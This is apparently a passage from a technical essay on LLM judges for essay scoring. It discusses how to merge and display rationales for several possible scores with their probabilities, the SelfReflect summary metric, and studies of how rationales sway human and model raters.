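*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different measure, "Rationale Quality", for comparisons in which one response contains a known error. When the judge's verdict is correct, an evaluator model checks whether the judge's rationale identifies the relevant error or just restates the verdict. On a difficult set, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.0% (interval 25% to 100%). But its verdicts were often wrong, and it gave both a correct verdict and a supporting rationale on only an estimated 20.3% of all items.

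The evaluator agreed with one human annotator on 91.7% of 120 rationales, although the annotator could see the evaluator's labels. The larger problem for unchosen options is that the measure includes only items where the judge's verdict was correct. When a judge wrongly answers "A is better", the correct answer, "B is better", is among the options it did not choose, and a good rationale for that option could help a reader catch the mistake.

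A developer could use the same kind of benchmark to test option-conditioned rationales. The developer would force the correct verdict on items the judge got wrong and check whether the rationale identifies the known error. They would also force the wrong verdict on items the judge got right and check whether the rationale invents an error in the better response. A judge that identifies the real error in the first case and reports finding none in the second is doing more than justifying whatever verdict it is given.

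## Combining the rationales and showing them to readers

A developer who has one rationale for a score of 3 and another for a 4 still has to decide what to show the writer of Essay 1. A poor layout can hide the judge's probabilities as thoroughly as a single rationale does.

### Three versions for Essay 1

The simplest version prints all five rationales at equal length. For the first essay, the rationales for 1, 2 and 5 then take up three fifths of the text, although those scores had a combined probability of 0.16. For Essay 2, the rationale for a 3 gets only a fifth of the text, although that score had a probability of 0.97, so neither writer could tell from the text whether the score was close. Printing the probabilities above the rationales would help, but the writers would still have to read several rationales for improbable scores, and those are the ones most likely to be strained.

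The second version shows only the rationales for 3 and 4, each under its own probability, and adds a line such as "Other scores: 16%, mostly a 2". This suits someone handling an appeal, who needs the full case for each score. But the writer has to compare the two rationales and may miss the one point on which they disagree.

The third version makes the comparison for the reader in one paragraph. It covers what the rationales agree on, where they differ, and how probable each score was. This one merges the two invented rationales for Essay 1:

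> The judge gave this essay a 3 (46%), but a 4 was nearly as probable (38%). In both rationales, the thesis is clear, each claim has one example, and the essay cites no sources. They differ on whether this is enough evidence. The essay is a 3 if one anecdote per claim is too little, and a 4 if specific, relevant examples are enough, in which case the missing discussion of cost keeps it from a 5. The remaining 16% is mostly on a 2.

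Because the two rationales were unusually short, this is about as long as both together. It saves the writer from having to compare them but doesn't reduce the reading. The two sentences that begin with "If" matter most because they leave the disagreement open. A model asked to merge the rationales may instead compromise and write that the evidence is "fairly good", which neither rationale supports. That would hide the disagreement, as a mean of 3.32 does.

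A program should insert the probabilities from the stored distribution, because a model may misquote them. A person or a second model can then check that every reason in the paragraph comes from one of the rationales. A reason that appears in only one rationale, such as the missing discussion of cost, should stay attached to that rationale's score.

Merging also works better when one score is much more probable than the other. If a judge gave a probability of 0.80 to a 3 and 0.16 to a 4, two rationales of equal length would make the score look contested. A merged paragraph can explain the 3 and cover the 4 in a single sentence. Merging is a sensible default for most writers, as long as anyone who wants to appeal can open the original rationales.

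### What an ideal summary contains

A merged paragraph is a summary of what the judge might have written, and *SelfReflect* has a definition of an ideal summary for models that answer questions. Sample $N$ answers from a model, $A^{(1:N)}$, and write a summary $S$ of them. The summary is ideal if it carries the same information about a further answer $B$ as the samples do:

$$I(A^{(1:N)}; B) = I(S; B),$$

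where $I$ is mutual information, measured over many questions. The equation holds exactly when the summary and the samples lead to the same predictions about the next answer. A summary can therefore fail by leaving out an answer that the model sometimes gives, or by adding one that it never gives. It can also fail by getting the proportions wrong.

In the paper's example, a model asked for the main city of France usually names Paris but sometimes Marseille or Toulouse. The summary "The capital of France is Paris" leaves out the other two cities, while a remark that Orléans was once the capital adds information that isn't in the samples. Someone who has read only an ideal summary for Essay 1 should expect a score of 4 in about 38 of the next 100 runs, and should expect the rationales for that score to treat the examples as adequate evidence.

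Whole texts are too varied to compare directly, so the *SelfReflect* score tests one word at a time. The researchers sample a new answer, blank out a word, and have a second model fill the gap twice, once with the summary in its context and once with 50 sampled answers. For question $q$, summary $s$ and missing word $b_i$, the score is the distance between the two predictions:

$$W_1\big(p_J(b_i \mid q, s, b_{-i}),\ p_J(b_i \mid q, a^{(1:N)}, b_{-i})\big).$$

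Here $b_{-i}$ is the rest of the new answer and $p_J$ gives the second model's probabilities. $W_1$, the 1-Wasserstein distance, measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. In an example about Australia's first prime minister, the second model gives "Barton" a probability of 0.70 for the gap in "Edmund _ was elected in 1901" when given the summary, and 0.78 when given the samples. The score is the average distance over 50 new answers per question and all their words except very common ones. Lower scores are better.

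In 93.2% of pairs, the score ranked a good summary above one that left out some possibilities or details. A small model prompted to rate how well each summary matched the samples did so in 47.3% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing. A stronger model might do better, but developers have reason not to assume that an LLM judge can tell whether a merged paragraph has left something out.

### Models summarising their own answers

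The researchers then tested whether 20 models could summarise their own possible answers. The table gives the results for four of them, in thousandths.

| Model | One ordinary answer | Summary in one reply | Reasoning, then summary | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |

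Without samples in context, models generally described their range of answers no better than if they had given a single answer. When they reasoned about the possibilities first, 17 of the 20 models scored worse. The paper concludes that no single-reply method beat an ordinary answer, though its figures show gains of at most two points for three small models. When given 20 of its own samples, every model except the smallest improved on its ordinary answer, by 4 to 14 points. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries of its samples scored 88, and summaries that people wrote from such samples scored 90.

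One ordinary answer is a stronger baseline than it looks, because Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time to half the questions. For those questions, a single answer is the best possible summary, much as one rationale is enough for Essay 2.

Summaries written without samples also listed alternatives when there were none. On questions to which Qwen2.5 72B always gave the same answer, two thirds of its reasoned summaries still mentioned several options, compared with 85% on questions where its answers varied. The summaries were only weakly connected to the model's real uncertainty, though the paper goes slightly too far in describing them as almost independent of it. A judge that wrote a merged paragraph from scratch might therefore call Essay 2 a close decision. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries improved its results on the questions it had trained on but not on new ones.

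So the model that writes the merged paragraph should read the rationales, and it also needs the probability of each score. The models in *SelfReflect* read random samples, in which a common answer appears more often than a rare one. But one option-conditioned rationale for a 3 and one for a 4 don't show which score is more likely.

### A proposal for scoring merged rationales

*SelfReflect* tested its score on short answers to factual questions, so applying it to judges' rationales is a proposal. A developer would sample 50 verdicts from the judge at temperature 1, each followed by its rationale, and use them as the reference set. Forced decoding could produce a similar set with exact proportions. For Essay 1, that set would have 23 rationales for a 3, 19 for a 4, five for a 2, two for a 5 and one for a 1. The second model would then fill gaps in new rationales, once with the merged paragraph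 in its context and once with the reference set.

The merged paragraph is best compared with simpler outputs, such as the rationale for the verdict alone or the two leading rationales without their probabilities. It should score clearly better than the single rationale on essays like Essay 1, but about the same on essays like Essay 2. If it does equally well on both kinds of essay, the score probably reflects style.

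The score ignores length, and the researchers warn that pasting all 50 samples together would probably score very well, so developers should report each version's length alongside its score. A more important weakness for judges is that the verdict is only one word among dozens, and the second model can often guess it from the rest of the rationale. A paragraph that swapped the probabilities of 3 and 4 might therefore score only slightly lower.

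The probabilities are easy to check separately because a judge has only a few options. The researchers did this for multiple-choice questions by comparing the percentages stated in a summary with the model's real ones. They used the Wasserstein distance, which also suits an ordered scale if the developer measures in scale points how far probability has to move. Moving 0.10 of the probability from a 3 to a 4 then adds 0.10 to the distance, and moving it from a 1 to a 4 adds 0.30. Neither check replaces the edit test for faithfulness.

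### What readers do with a case for each answer

Even an accurate set of rationales can mislead if readers give each one too much weight. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on 100 commonsense questions, half of them about social situations. For each question, they took the correct answer and one wrong answer and had GPT-4o write separate arguments for and against each. Five people rated each answer in each condition, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The ratings without a rationale, shown in the first column of the table, came from an earlier study and are calculated here from the changes the paper reports.

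| Mean rating by people | No rationale | Case for | Case against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions, correct answer | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social questions, wrong answer | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Difference | 1.77 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| General questions, correct answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General questions, wrong answer | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |
| Difference | 1.94 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.46 |

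The "case for" column comes closest to giving one rationale per option, because every answer has an argument in its favour. Wrong answers gained nearly half a point, while correct answers lost a quarter of a point on social questions and almost half a point on general ones, so the difference between them shrank by more than 40% on both sets. Adding the case against each answer restored some of the difference on general questions but none on social ones.

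Surprisingly, an argument for a correct answer can lower that answer's rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that when a rationale argues that an obvious answer is plausible, people infer that it is only plausible. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a careful defence of the 3 for Essay 2 could make a clear verdict look doubtful, and a short statement that the judge was nearly certain would help the writer more.

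The 17 language models in the study rated correct answers higher when given an argument for them, but they raised their ratings of wrong answers by more, so the difference between the two also shrank for the models. With arguments for both answers present, the OpenAI models' average difference on general questions fell from 2.06 to 1.27. This is another reason to be cautious about letting a model rescore an essay from its rationales.

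These figures probably overstate the danger for a well-designed display. The raters saw one answer at a time and no probabilities, so the experiment does not show whether displaying "2%" above a rationale for a score of 1 would cancel the rationale's effect. Shortening weak rationales may not help, because a rationale's length hardly predicted how far the ratings moved. But GPT-4o wrote all the rationales, so their lengths may not have varied much. Leaving out improbable scores, as the 0.15 threshold does, avoids the problem.

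An earlier experiment showed people the opposing cases side by side. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people checked claims designed to be hard to verify, half of them true. People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, and those who also read an explanation from ChatGPT were right 74% of the time. But when the explanation was wrong, those who read it were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help on the same claims.

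Another group read one explanation of why the claim was true and one of why it was false, without learning which answer ChatGPT favoured. These readers were significantly less likely to follow a wrong explanation. Their overall accuracy was no better than that of people who read Wikipedia passages. The Wikipedia readers were right 73% of the time but took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people who read a single explanation.

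The explanations for the wrong side could be very poor. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. To argue that it was false, ChatGPT cited discussions of future missions as proof of further visits and said that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". A careful reader can catch both mistakes, and newer models would make fewer of them. A weak argument for giving an essay a 4 is harder to catch, because no fact about the essay determines what counts as adequate evidence.

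The essay itself is the equivalent of the Wikipedia passage. If each reason in the merged paragraph links to the sentences it describes, the writer can check it in seconds. Si and colleagues found no advantage in adding an explanation to the passages people were shown, but a writer who receives a score needs some reason for it, so the explanation can't be left out here.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

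In these experiments the reader made the decision, as a teacher does when an LLM judge only suggests a score. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that such a reader should not get a recommendation, because a recommendation with reasons invites people to fix on one answer and then accept or reject it. The reasons usually support that answer and count against the others, so they are little help to someone who suspects that another answer is right. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which helps people narrow the options and then gives them the evidence for and against whichever option they want to examine.

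His example is a tool that helps doctors diagnose skin lesions but leaves the diagnosis to them. It has seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three that are likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it.

Part of the case rests on a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. Applied to essays, this is a reason to show a teacher the evidence against a 3 as well as the evidence for a 4. The contrastive prompt described earlier produces some evidence against the other scores, since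 the judge must explain what keeps the essay from the next score up.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the proposal on people. Their system gave positive and negative evidence for each hypothesis. Participants who saw this evidence made more accurate decisions and relied on the system less than those who received a recommendation, or an explanation without one. However, they were slightly more likely than those who received a recommendation to ignore the system when it was right. These results support showing several options more strongly than Si and colleagues' results do, although the system produced its evidence with a formal method for weighing each piece of information, not with a language model arguing for an option.

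The most practical objection is reading time. If a rationale is 110 words long and a teacher reads 240 words a minute, reading five rationales for each of the 2,000 essays that failed the 0.90 test in the earlier example would take about 76 hours, and reading two would take about 31. Miller accepts that his approach demands more effort, and that people tend to dislike tools that make them think harder even when those tools reduce blind reliance. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, describes the same trade-off and suggests medicine, law and critical infrastructure as suitable fields. An appeal against a grade usually meets Miller's conditions, but most LLM judging happens in bulk and meets none of them.

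False balance is harder to prevent under Miller's design, because he suggests that a tool might hide the probabilities to keep people from fixating on the most likely option. Without them, an argument for a score of 1 looks just as serious as an argument for a 3. To prevent this, he filters the options and highlights only those whose probability is close enough to the highest. For Essay 1, that would leave 3 and 4, the same pair that the 0.15 threshold selects.

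Whether to hide the judge's probabilities at first depends on whether the reader will set the final score. A teacher who will set it can read the arguments for a 3 and a 4 without the verdict or the probabilities, choose a provisional score, and then see what the judge preferred. This lets the teacher form an opinion without the judge's influence and still reconsider it after seeing the probabilities. A student should see the probabilities from the start, because the score has already been set and the student needs them to decide whether to challenge it.

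Asking readers which version they like best is a poor way to choose between these designs. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) found that plausibility, defined as sounding right "regardless of truth", was among the strongest predictors of which answers to mathematics and logic questions people preferred. A persuasive case for a score of 1 could do well on such a test even if the score was wrong.

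A better test would count how many students ask for a second marking. A developer could randomly assign students to see the verdict with one rationale, the two leading rationales, or the merged paragraph, and compare the request rates. A good display should increase requests to re-mark essays like Essay 1 and leave them low for essays like Essay 2. If requests rise equally for both, the display is making students doubt their scores without helping them see which scores were close.
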